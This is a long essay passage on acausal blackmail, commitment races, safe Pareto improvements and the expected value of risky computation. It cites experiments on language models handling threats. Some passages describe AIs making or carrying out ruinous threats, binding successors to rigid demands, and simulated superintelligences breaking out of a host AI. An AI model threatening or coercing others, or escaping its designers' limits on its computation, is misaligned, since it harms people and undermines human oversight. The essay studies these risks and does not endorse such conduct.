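Accurate modelling is a harder condition to meet. Somebody who only imagines a hostile AI makes up both the demand and the threat. He would imagine the same things whether or not any real AI would punish him, so no AI can gain his compliance by being willing to punish. The people in the example avoid this problem by reading code. As with the universal prior, a full simulation may not be necessary, since a superintelligence might be able to prove what a whole class of AIs would do. But that possibility gives a person very little reason to worry about a superintelligence he can only picture vaguely.

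The threatener has a similar problem. It must pick out its victims from all the civilizations that might exist, and predict what they will do while they are predicting it. It could save effort by estimating how often civilizations of a general type comply. But if it also punishes by type, no single civilization can escape punishment by complying, so none has a reason to comply.

Punishing a victim that has already refused also uses resources, and it can't undo the refusal. A threatener that considers only future consequences will skip the punishment, and a victim that models it well will foresee this. The threatener therefore has to bind itself beforehand or follow an updateless policy, and that policy must still bring a net gain. If the threatener gains 10 units from each victim that complies and loses 1 unit on each punishment, it comes out ahead only if more than one victim in 11 complies.

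If each condition had a one-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about once in 3,000 cases. Those odds would be low enough to dismiss an ordinary threat, but a sufficiently terrible punishment could still dominate an expected-value calculation. The main reply to acausal blackmail, that an agent known to refuse isn't worth threatening, doesn't depend on these estimates.

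### Refusing to pay

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, such as in a predictor's model of the agent. The agent chooses the output that would have the best overall results across every place the procedure runs. If a threatener runs the procedure to find out whether a threat would work, and the output is a refusal, the threatener has nothing to gain by making the threat.

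Benjamin Levinstein and Soares illustrate the theory with a case called XOR blackmail in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. XOR is a logical term meaning that exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

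Evidential decision theory recommends paying because, once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites. But suppose 1 percent of houses have them. A homeowner whose policy is to pay will get the letter whenever her house is sound, so her expected loss is $10,000 from termites plus $990 in payments. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, so her expected loss is $10,000. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing. Causal decision theory does too, because paying can't remove termites. But an agent following causal decision theory will give in to an ordinary threat if the threat is credible and the punishment would be worse than complying.

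XOR blackmail isn't strictly a threat, because the predictor would never put termites in anyone's house. Refusing saves the homeowner the payments and leaves her risk of termites unchanged. With a real threat, refusing can also prevent the harm, but only if the threatener predicts the refusal before committing to the threat.

People disagree about whether it would. In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, one reader expects smart agents to solve the problem with decision theories of this family. An agent could adopt a policy that gives a fair split to anyone who responds sensibly to it, and avoids destroying everything if they don't. Nobody would then gain by committing to threaten it. DiGiovanni replies that this holds only if the threatener knows the policy. A threatener that expected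 a different policy may already have committed itself. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes a strategy that is best given what an agent believed when choosing it from one that turns out best. Intelligence helps an agent choose well given its beliefs, but its beliefs about a stranger can still be wrong.

DiGiovanni's reply seems right, and it matters most for an agent that meets a threat before it has settled its policy. Suppose a threatener thinks such an agent has a 30 percent chance of giving in. That is well above one in 11, so the threatener commits to the threat, and if the agent then thinks it over and refuses, it suffers the punishment. The threatener may have modelled only the agent's early, undecided state, so it may miss the refusal that a defender of functional decision theory could say an accurate predictor would have foreseen.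 To be safe, the agent needs a settled policy that others can recognize before they commit to threats, so it has a reason to settle one quickly.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) is about the danger of committing quickly. It considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and wouldn't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more to them. Each can gain by committing before it learns what the others have done.

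The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare (drive straight) or swerve. These payoffs, with player 1's first, are from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

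A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gets 5, because the other driver's best response is to swerve and get 1. The driver who learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond is at a disadvantage, regardless of who committed first. An agent that thinks for longer before binding itself is more likely to work out what others have committed to, and then to give in. Kokotajlo adds that in acausal bargaining other agents are in effect observing one's thoughts, so bluffing is impossible and there is constant pressure to commit before thinking further. Becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once.

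If both drivers throw away their steering wheels before checking what the other has done, each gets −9. Suppose two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. Throwing away the wheel to commit to driving straight is then better than keeping it only if the chance that the other driver has already done so is below one in six. This should discourage a careful driver from committing. But to estimate that chance, the driver has to think about the other driver, and may discover that the other has already thrown away the wheel.

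Commitments can also conflict when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely, but define bullying by different theories of fair division. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B can choose a deal that gives A 10 and B nothing, one that gives A nothing and B 10, one that gives A 8 and B 6, or a lottery between these deals. The Nash solution gives A 8 and B 6, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A has committed to fight for the Nash solution and B for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they go to war, although either solution would have given each at least 6.

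Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent may fail to foresee this problem and commit to something better, because the incentive to commit early leads agents to do so while they are still ignorant, when they may miss mistakes that they would later find obvious. He also argues that AIs might carry out ruinous threats even though people seldom do, because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, could prove that it had done so, and might be harder to retaliate against or care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. When he first learned about updatelessness years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

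Conditional commitments might help, but each side may have a reason not to make them. DiGiovanni considers two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other's was incompatible. But an AI known to have made that promise gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

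An agent might also avoid learning what its rival has committed to. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni describes an agent that wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet commit to it credibly. Meanwhile, a rival could commit to a high demand, but this would benefit the rival only if the demand influenced the agent. The agent can remove that incentive by cutting itself off from news of the rival's commitments until it is ready to make its own. DiGiovanni warns that the rival might use the same tactic.

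### Committing first and simulating afterwards

The post about the paperclip maker recommends a similar precaution. Before the people in the example simulated anything, they should have bound themselves never to concede to threats, and to do half as much harm to any attacker as it did to them. The AI would then have found that threatening them brought only losses. The post argues that an agent need not hurry to commit, as long as it does so before it reads others' commitments and before it has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it and read its commitments.

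The post proposes a rule for dividing a pie, meant to stop such commitments from ending in disaster. Each side decides how much to claim without looking at the other's claim. If both claim 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remaining 49 percent. Each also destroys a further half a percent of the pie from the other's share for every 1 percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side's cuts prompt more cuts by the other, but the process settles with each holding 47 percent.

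The extra punishment deters greedy claims. Without it, somebody who claimed 70 percent would get it from an opponent who claimed only 30, and would still get 49 percent from one who claimed 51, so a greedy claim would never leave them worse off. But the rule works well only if the claims add up to about 100 percent. If both sides claim d percent of the pie, where d is more than 50, each gets 200 − 3d percent.

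| Each side claims | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 65% | 5% |

The two AIs that each demanded 60 percent would therefore destroy three-fifths of the pie. According to the post, superintelligent agents should guess each other's claims accurately, but the argument about commitment races calls this into question.

The author soon became less confident, and in an update on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent, because each side must choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced. On 16 April the author conceded a possibly fatal flaw involving "rocks", agents so rigid that nobody can negotiate with them. An agent that plans to resist all threats could do better by making an exception for any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such a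 rock avoids a pointless fight, and the exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it applies only to those who didn't know about it. But if sensible agents add this exception, becoming a rock in ignorance is a winning strategy after all, and the race may begin again.

A commenter suggests avoiding this by treating the refusal of a rock as punishment for the earlier decision to become one. If unfair bargainers often turn themselves into rocks, others will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks. The author came to think that this might be the better account. It requires the bargainer to have anticipated the refusal before becoming a rock, even if the bargainer was much simpler than the agent that refuses. The author guesses that this is possible because a complex mind may decide by simpler rules that others can imagine. The author still offers a way to limit the damage from a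 small overlap between claims, but no longer claims that avoiding simulation is enough to make an agent safe.

### Commitments that allow for learning

An early commitment may rest on ignorance, so one might try to make it revisable. In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed open-minded updatelessness, which does this for one kind of ignorance, the failure to think of a possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds that possibility to its original prior and follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior. It doesn't otherwise update on what it has learned about its situation.

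Suppose an agent has committed to fighting anyone who demands more than half of a resource. It then meets another agent with the same commitment but a different way of measuring the resource, so each thinks the other is demanding too much. If the first agent had never considered that honest parties might measure differently, it can now adopt the policy it would have chosen had it thought of this, which might be to accept any reasonable measure. An ordinary updateless agent would have to fight. Revising a commitment this way requires a probability for something the agent had not thought of, and there may be no definite answer about what that probability should have been. A rival could also exploit the method by drawing the agent's attention only to possibilities that favour concessions. The method works only if the agent recognizes its mistake before the fighting starts.

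A more ambitious proposal is to design agents for which no information is hazardous. Such an agent could learn that the other driver in Chicken has committed to daring without simply swerving. It would first try to agree on a fair joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each driver on average. If the other driver had committed to daring, the agent would dare back just often enough to make the other driver regret it. With the payoffs above, that is slightly more than one time in seven, which brings the committed driver's expected payoff below 3.

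This policy leaves the agent worse off whenever deterrence fails. Against a driver who will dare whatever happens, the agent expects about −0.4, whereas it would have gotten 1 by swerving. Suppose everyone would exploit an agent that always swerves, and daring back deters all but a fraction r of them. Then the policy is worth adopting if r is below about 58 percent. An agent therefore has to estimate how many others it can deter, and it can't safely investigate each of them first, because what it learns may tempt it to give in.

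Soto's doubts about updateless agents apply here too. He thinks only a completely updateless agent could be immune to harmful information, and that such an agent's prior will leave out much of a complicated world. The other side might also have a different idea of fairness and punish the agent for not sharing it. The proposal would work well among agents who expect each other to use it and have similar ideas of fairness, but it can't guarantee either condition.

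Agents in these cases have reason to avoid information because somebody else is predicting what they will do with it. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers agents who follow evidential decision theory and influence each other only because they reason alike, without predicting each other. These agents seek evidence in a fairly commonsense way. They will gather it if doing so takes few enough resources and the evidence might show that a deal isn't worth making. So acausal influence doesn't by itself make knowledge harmful.

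### Making failed threats less harmful

Another approach is to reduce the damage if bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. DiGiovanni describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

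Caspar Oesterheld proposed the earliest version, the surrogate goal, in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's history in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, whose AI makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore has his AI care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work.

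Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and his AI refuses 60 percent of threats. Without the surrogate goal, each threat costs him $300 on average in carried-out punishment, plus what he loses when the AI gives in. With the goal, Alice gets her way just as often, but a failed threat costs Bob nothing. The goal must be credible, because Alice will go back to the original threat if she suspects the AI doesn't mind her burning money. If the AI cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to switch, so Bob may want it to give in to the original threat slightly less often.

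Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply a related method to Chicken. In their version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. She would never normally do this, because swerving always gives her more. The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" as mere tokens, and commit to a prearranged plan for each result.

| Tokens chosen (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players actually do |
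|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives keep the same pattern. A driver who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to choose the "dare" token. Neither driver is worse off in any of the four cases, and if both are stubborn, each loses 2 instead of 9. The argument relies on a formal assumption, stated in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that people play two games with the same structure in the same way.

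Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also trade with an outsider whose payoff depends on the tokens, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. But parties who can't communicate can't pay each other or sign an agreement. Building the improvement into each agent's own program is more promising for acausal bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first predict the default outcome. If both programs are set to replace that outcome with the same better one, they do so, and otherwise they act as they would have anyway. Two agents heading for war could, for example, agree to honour the result of a simulated war. Each would still have to know the other's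 program, so vague speculation about a distant AI wouldn't be enough.

These methods can also backfire. An agent that expects conflict to do little damage may demand more, just as an insured driver may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers asking agents to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Even then, an agent might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to take part. If it had known that a particular agent wouldn't, it would have demanded only 50 percent from that agent. Agents might also fight over which improvement to use.

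Timing is also a problem, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Haste and delay could therefore both do harm. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that very limited capacity is slowing the center's work on these questions.

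### How language models respond

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was as likely to give in to one as to the other. Instructing the model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without access to the original. The researchers kept the last step separate because a model that had seen the original threat, in which nobody would really be hurt, might be less likely to give in. They also tried training a model to do the rewriting.

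The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on the models' other behavior. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is very old by 2026 standards, so newer models may follow plain instructions better. The tests measured how the models responded to a threat, not whether a real threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to switch.

Acausal threats also depend on how well others can predict a model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves, so cooperation depended on the expected match in choices rather than on identity. Telling models to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions. Given a model's choices in five to ten scenarios, a simple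 method could explain about half of the variation in its behavior in new scenarios. That is useful for an ordinary negotiator, but far less accurate than a threatener needs to target only those who will give in.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. That theory recommends refusing blackmail, but a model that endorses it might still give in under pressure, and the endorsement may not last. Another model, Kimi K2.6, became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. A developer who wanted a model to refuse threats would have to check that later training on unrelated games hadn't changed its policy.

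## When extra computation has negative expected value

Inner optimizers, corrupted memory, simulated adversaries and blackmail are very different hazards, but they all enter an expected-utility calculation in the same place. Let U₀ be the utility an agent expects if it decides without running some computation. Let U₁ be what it would expect if it could learn the result with nothing else changing, and let U₂ be what it expects from actually running the computation. Leaving aside time and energy, the value of the computation is

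U₂ − U₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁).

The informational gain, U₁ − U₀, is never negative by Good's theorem, provided the agent trusts itself to respond well to what it learns. The change due to side effects, U₂ − U₁, can be positive or negative. For an agent that trusts itself, free computation therefore does net harm only if its side effects are bad enough to outweigh the informational gain.

For most programs the side-effect term is close enough to zero to ignore, but it is harder to ignore for AI agents that use tools while they reason. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's approach to agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It points out that their deliberation isn't purely internal, since a tool may carry out actions as well as return information. For example, an agent that clicks a button to find out what it does also triggers the button's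 action.

### How much harm cancels the gain

In the running example, computing a distant digit of pi before choosing between a safe 5 and a risky 12 is worth 2.8. Suppose running the program has a 1 percent chance of causing harm H. The computation is then worth 2.8 − 0.01 × H, which is a net loss once H exceeds 280, or about 23 times the largest payoff in the decision. If the chance of harm is one in a million, H has to exceed 2.8 million.

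It takes less harm to make a less informative computation a net loss. The test that is right 80 percent of the time gains only 1.64, so if it has a 1 percent chance of causing harm H, it becomes a net loss once H exceeds 164. If a computation can't change the decision, any expected harm is a reason not to run it.

The gain from extra computation can never exceed the value of perfect information, which is 2.8 here, but the harm has no such limit because the side effects may have nothing to do with the decision. A program that picks a restaurant can benefit its user by at most the difference between a bad dinner and a good one, but it could do far more damage if it corrupts the memory of a hospital's computer.

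This argument requires a specific reason to think that running the computation makes harm more likely, such as a search through millions of unknown programs on a machine that doesn't isolate them. A remote possibility of disaster isn't enough, because the side-effect term compares running the computation with not running it. Opening a spreadsheet might conceivably cause a disaster or prevent one, and without evidence favouring either possibility, the two roughly cancel. If we counted only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster worth 10 billion units, every spreadsheet would have an expected harm of 10, and the argument would rule out all calculation.

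### The next unit of compute and the total

A computation may be worthwhile as a whole even if the next unit of compute does net harm. Suppose n units of compute bring a benefit of 3 × log₂(n), so each doubling adds 3, and an expected harm of 0.01 × n.

| Units of compute | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| 433 | 26.3 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
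| 1,000 | 29.9 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 3,540 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 100.0 | −60.1 |

After n units of computation, one more unit adds about 4.33/n to the benefit and 0.01 to the expected harm, so further units have negative expected value beyond about n = 433. The total expected value of the computation stays positive until about n = 3,540. An agent that used 1,000 units would have thought for too long, but it would still be much better off than if it hadn't thought at all.

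These curves are illustrative assumptions, and there seem to be no measurements of the real ones. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) describes the standard picture, which has one curve for the value of the decision, one for the cost of computing, and one for the difference between them. Including costs in that picture can never raise a policy's value, whereas adding side effects to it can, because some side effects are good.

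How the harm varies with the amount of computation matters as much as how large it is. Suppose the harm is a fixed 30 that occurs as soon as the agent starts, perhaps because a rival notices and retaliates. Every further unit of computation then adds value, but the net total is negative until n reaches 1,024. An agent that can run only 500 units shouldn't start, while one that can run 5,000 should, for a net value of about 7. If an agent has already started by mistake, it should continue, since stopping won't undo the harm.

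Now suppose the harm is a single disaster with a harm value of 20, which each unit has a one-in-2,000 chance of causing. The first unit again has an expected harm of 0.01. The net value peaks at 22.5 near n = 580 and falls to 18.5 near n = 4,800. It then rises again, because by then the disaster has probably happened and can't happen again. Beyond about 18,400 units, the net value is higher than at the first peak. An agent that stops when the next unit would lower the net value would never get past the first peak. A prudent agent might still stop there if it doubted that the disaster could happen only once.

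A good policy can also lose in a particular case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a move that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. If simulations are cheap enough, the best policy keeps simulating the uncertain move at least until its successes and failures differ by two. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations have a four-in-nine chance of producing another tie, so there is no limit to how long the agent may have to continue. It can spend more than the decision was worth, even though it was right to continue at every step. If each simulation did a little harm instead of costing a little money, the harm could build up in the same way.

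### Running a computation and being able to run it

Suppose the program that computes the digit has a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Running it is then worth 2.8 − 10 = −7.2. An agent that knows this won't run it and will take the safe 5 as before, so it is no worse off for being able to run the program. In general, an agent that can choose whether to run a computation worth v gets the larger of v and 0. By this reasoning, extra computing capacity can't do harm, though it may be wasted.

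The argument resembles Good's proof and has similar weaknesses. It assumes that the agent already knows what v is, that nobody else reacts to the capacity, and that the agent will act on its own best judgement.

### Deciding whether to think

Estimating v takes computation, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate it. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967, with an example much like the one here. He observed that expected utility theory would require someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that "would entail paradox".

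Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, the options are amounts of money. The next level adds ways of deliberating about the amount, the level after that adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and so on. Thorstad notes that the cognitive effort required rises rapidly from level to level, while the benefits soon diminish. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) concludes from the regress that reasoning about the resources reasoning uses can't give an adequate account of bounded agents.

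Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress does have an end. Suppose an agent can take $100, or take a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Since it can't see the answer at a glance, it also has the option of trying to calculate it. It may be unsure how hard that will be, so it has the further option of looking for a better method. Lipman writes U for the operation that takes a set of options and gives the agent's uncertainty about them, and D for the operation that takes some uncertainty and gives the options for resolving it. The regress ends at a set of options O for which

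O = D(U(O)),

because O then already contains every way of thinking further about O. Lipman proves that such a set always exists, although reaching it may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The agent then chooses whatever it perceives as best.

Thorstad objects that such long sequences have little to do with a real bounded agent's situation. Lipman's answer is that the agent doesn't have to work through the sequence, which is only the theorist's way of describing everything the agent could do. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an agent judge danger. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". An agent that perceives a dangerous computation as harmless will run it, and under Lipman's theory this is the right choice given the agent's perceptions.

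In practice, people cut the regress short. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) studies how to divide effort between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it, and notes that it may sometimes be best to spend little or no effort on deciding. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. They instead have a designer choose a good program in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to justify each step of its thinking.

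Stopping the regress early is fairly safe when thinking only takes time. If checking a computation takes a tenth as long as running it, checking the check takes a tenth of that, and so on, even an endless series of checks adds only about 11 percent to the running time. Side effects don't necessarily shrink with each further check. Suppose a perfect check would show whether the digit program is safe. The agent could then run the program in the 99 percent of cases where it is safe, for an expected gain of 2.77. But if the check can trigger the 1,000 units of harm, it is worth running only if the chance of that is below about one in 360. A check that has to simulate the suspicious process in full detail may be just as dangerous as the process.

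A designer can sometimes avoid the problem with a rule that covers a whole class of computations. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* argues that people who wouldn't want a hostile superintelligence anywhere near them shouldn't want a simulated one inside their AI either, since it might break out. Another copy of the article, *distant SIs*, adds the dangers of blackmail and mind crime, and notes that unless an AI is meant to act with full autonomy, no known task requires it to think about distant superintelligences. If that is right, forbidding the whole subject loses almost no useful information, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm. The rule does require a way to recognize forbidden thoughts without thinking them through, and it would be much harder to justify for a subject the AI needed to understand.

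### When others respond to the capacity

An agent can also lose by having a capacity that it never uses. For example, a business partner could miss out on a deal worth 100 because he is able to simulate his colleague's choice of password, even if he never does. If an agent gains 2.8 from such a capacity in other ways, but would lose a deal worth 100 if people found out about it, the capacity is worth having only when the chance of discovery is below 2.8 percent.

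Ordinary game theory assumes that if one player switches strategies, the others' choices stay the same. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. In its example, each of two firms can sue the other. Suppose a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 100 if it is sued. Each firm then does better by suing whatever the other does, and both end up with −99. But suppose each firm believes that a decision to sue has a 2 percent chance of leaking, and that the other would then sue too. Suing now gains 1 but brings an expected loss of 2, so neither firm sues. Being partly visible to each other helps both firms here, which shows that other people's reactions can help as well as harm.

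Halpern and Pass also ask what rational players can do if they may hold any beliefs about how others would react. Even if all the players expect each other to be rational whatever they themselves do, a strategy is excluded only if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. If acquiring a computer is one of the strategies, refusing it is irrational by this test only if the worst outcome with the computer is better than the best outcome without it. This is seldom true, so an agent's reason to acquire computing power depends heavily on how it expects others to react.

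More capacity can hurt everyone who has it. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider the prisoner's dilemma played for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. With unlimited free computation, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Players will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the repeated version of Newcomb's problem.

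Now suppose that using memory lowers a player's payoff. A player can follow "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, without counting rounds. Ignoring the memory penalty, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 2 in that round but requires counting rounds. If players value each round at 95 percent of the one before and play 50 rounds, the gain is worth only about 0.15 at the outset, so any larger penalty makes tit for tat an equilibrium. If an upgrade removed the penalty for both players, this equilibrium would disappear, and each could go from getting 3 in every round to getting −3. If it removed the penalty for only one player, there would still be an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last round, when that player would defect.

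### When the agent can't rely on itself

Skyrms notes that Good's proof assumes the agent will choose the best act after learning something. His example is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. The argument that capacity can't hurt depends on the same assumption, because an agent may run a computation it knows is dangerous.

Suppose a new computer would let an agent run a safe program worth 2.8, and also the dangerous one worth −7.2. If the agent thinks it will run the dangerous program against its better judgement with probability t, the computer's expected value is 2.8 − 7.2 × t, so the agent should turn it down if t is above about 39 percent. This has the same structure as Neth's case of Ann, who declined to look at a coin because she might overreact. Similarly, a curious person might be better off not keeping an infohazard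 at home.

An agent that misjudges the odds won't see any reason to refuse extra computation. Suppose it uses that computation to consider 1,000 programs, of which 100 would each do 1,000 units of harm and the rest are safe. Its check catches 95 percent of the dangerous programs, but the agent believes the check never fails. It runs the 900 safe programs, gaining 2.8 units from each, along with five dangerous ones. It expects a gain of more than 2,500 units and suffers a net loss of about 2,500. A larger computer would let it consider more programs and lose more. The agent could learn that its check sometimes fails if it survives the first few failures.

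### Whose expected value

A computation's value also depends on who estimates it and when. Before simulating the predictor in Newcomb's problem, an agent can foresee that being disposed to act on the result will cost it $999,000. After the simulation, it regards the contents of the box as fixed, so it judges that the simulation did no harm. A designer who wants agents to end up rich should use the earlier estimate, because the later one leaves out the loss.

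Halpern and Pass give an example without a predictor. A program receives a random odd number of about 31 digits. It scores 2 points for correctly calling the number prime or composite, −1,000 for a wrong answer, and 1 for passing. Testing the number subtracts 2 points, so the best program passes. But if the number is prime, a program that just prints "prime" would score 2 without any computing. Halpern and Pass show that when computation lowers the score, the strategy that is best on average over all inputs may not be best for each input, although it is in ordinary games. Computing an answer one already knows always looks like a waste, so hindsight is a poor guide to whether the computation was worthwhile.

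A designer and an agent can disagree about the value of a computation even if they want the same things and the computation has no side effects. Neth mentions in a footnote that Good's argument doesn't work when one person decides whether another should learn something, a case Good discussed in 1974. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks the risky act has a 40 percent chance of paying off, while its designer puts the chance at 5 percent. Both think a free test is right 80 percent of the time. The agent expects the test to raise its payoff from 5 to 6.64. The designer expects the test to lower it to 4.33, because she thinks most favourable results will be false and knows the agent will act on them. She would want the agent to see the test only if she thought the risky act had at least a 15 percent chance of paying off.

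The gap can be much wider if the designer also cares about things the agent doesn't, such as beings who might suffer in a simulation. A designer can therefore have good reason to limit an agent's computing even when the agent, reasoning correctly from its own beliefs and goals, has good reason to want more.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, offer a decision theory that could accommodate many of these hazards. The agent chooses a Turing machine, which is an idealized computer program, instead of choosing an act directly. Let s be the state of the world and t the input that the program receives. The program M produces an act O(M, s, t) and has a "complexity" C(M, s, t), and its expected utility is

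Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

summed over all states and inputs. Halpern and Pass deliberately leave "complexity" open. It can stand for running time, for memory used, or for how hard the program is to find. The agent may be unsure what a program will output or how long it will take, so some of the states can be logically impossible ones, in which a prime number counts as composite.

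The theory can put a value on information that only makes a calculation easier. In one example, a number worth $1,000,000 to the agent is in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has time to try about a million combinations. That gives it roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, worth about 95 cents. The agent would learn nothing about the number inside from the first 20 digits of the combination, so by the usual definition they are worthless. But with them, it has only about a million combinations left to try and is certain to open the safe, so they are worth almost $1,000,000.

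The four kinds of harm fit into the theory with varying ease.

| Kind of harm | How the theory could represent it |
|---|---|
| From running | Give a high complexity to programs that corrupt memory or contain suffering minds, in the states where they do so |
| From use | Give a low utility to acting on a sabotaged plan, in the states where it is sabotaged |
| From learning | Give a high complexity to programs that reveal the harmful fact to the agent |
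| From disposition | Let the complexity of a program record how others would react to an agent that runs it |

The last two rows stretch the meaning of "complexity", but they are mathematically allowed because C can be any function of the program, the state and the input. In Newcomb's problem, C could mark every program that the predictor would expect to take both boxes, and the utility function could subtract the million for those programs. Under the theory, the best choice would then be a program that takes one box, because the agent chooses a whole program in advance, much as an updateless agent chooses a policy.

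Someone still has to know about the hazards to include them in C and u. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent can assign a probability to a program's finishing in time or giving the right answer, and acknowledge that calculating these probabilities also takes computation. In their work on games, they don't count the computation needed to find the best program, because players may have enough experience to know it. That is reasonable for a familiar game, but much less so for a search that might produce an inner optimizer nobody has seen before. The theory therefore handles hazards that the agent foresees, and avoids the regress by assumption.

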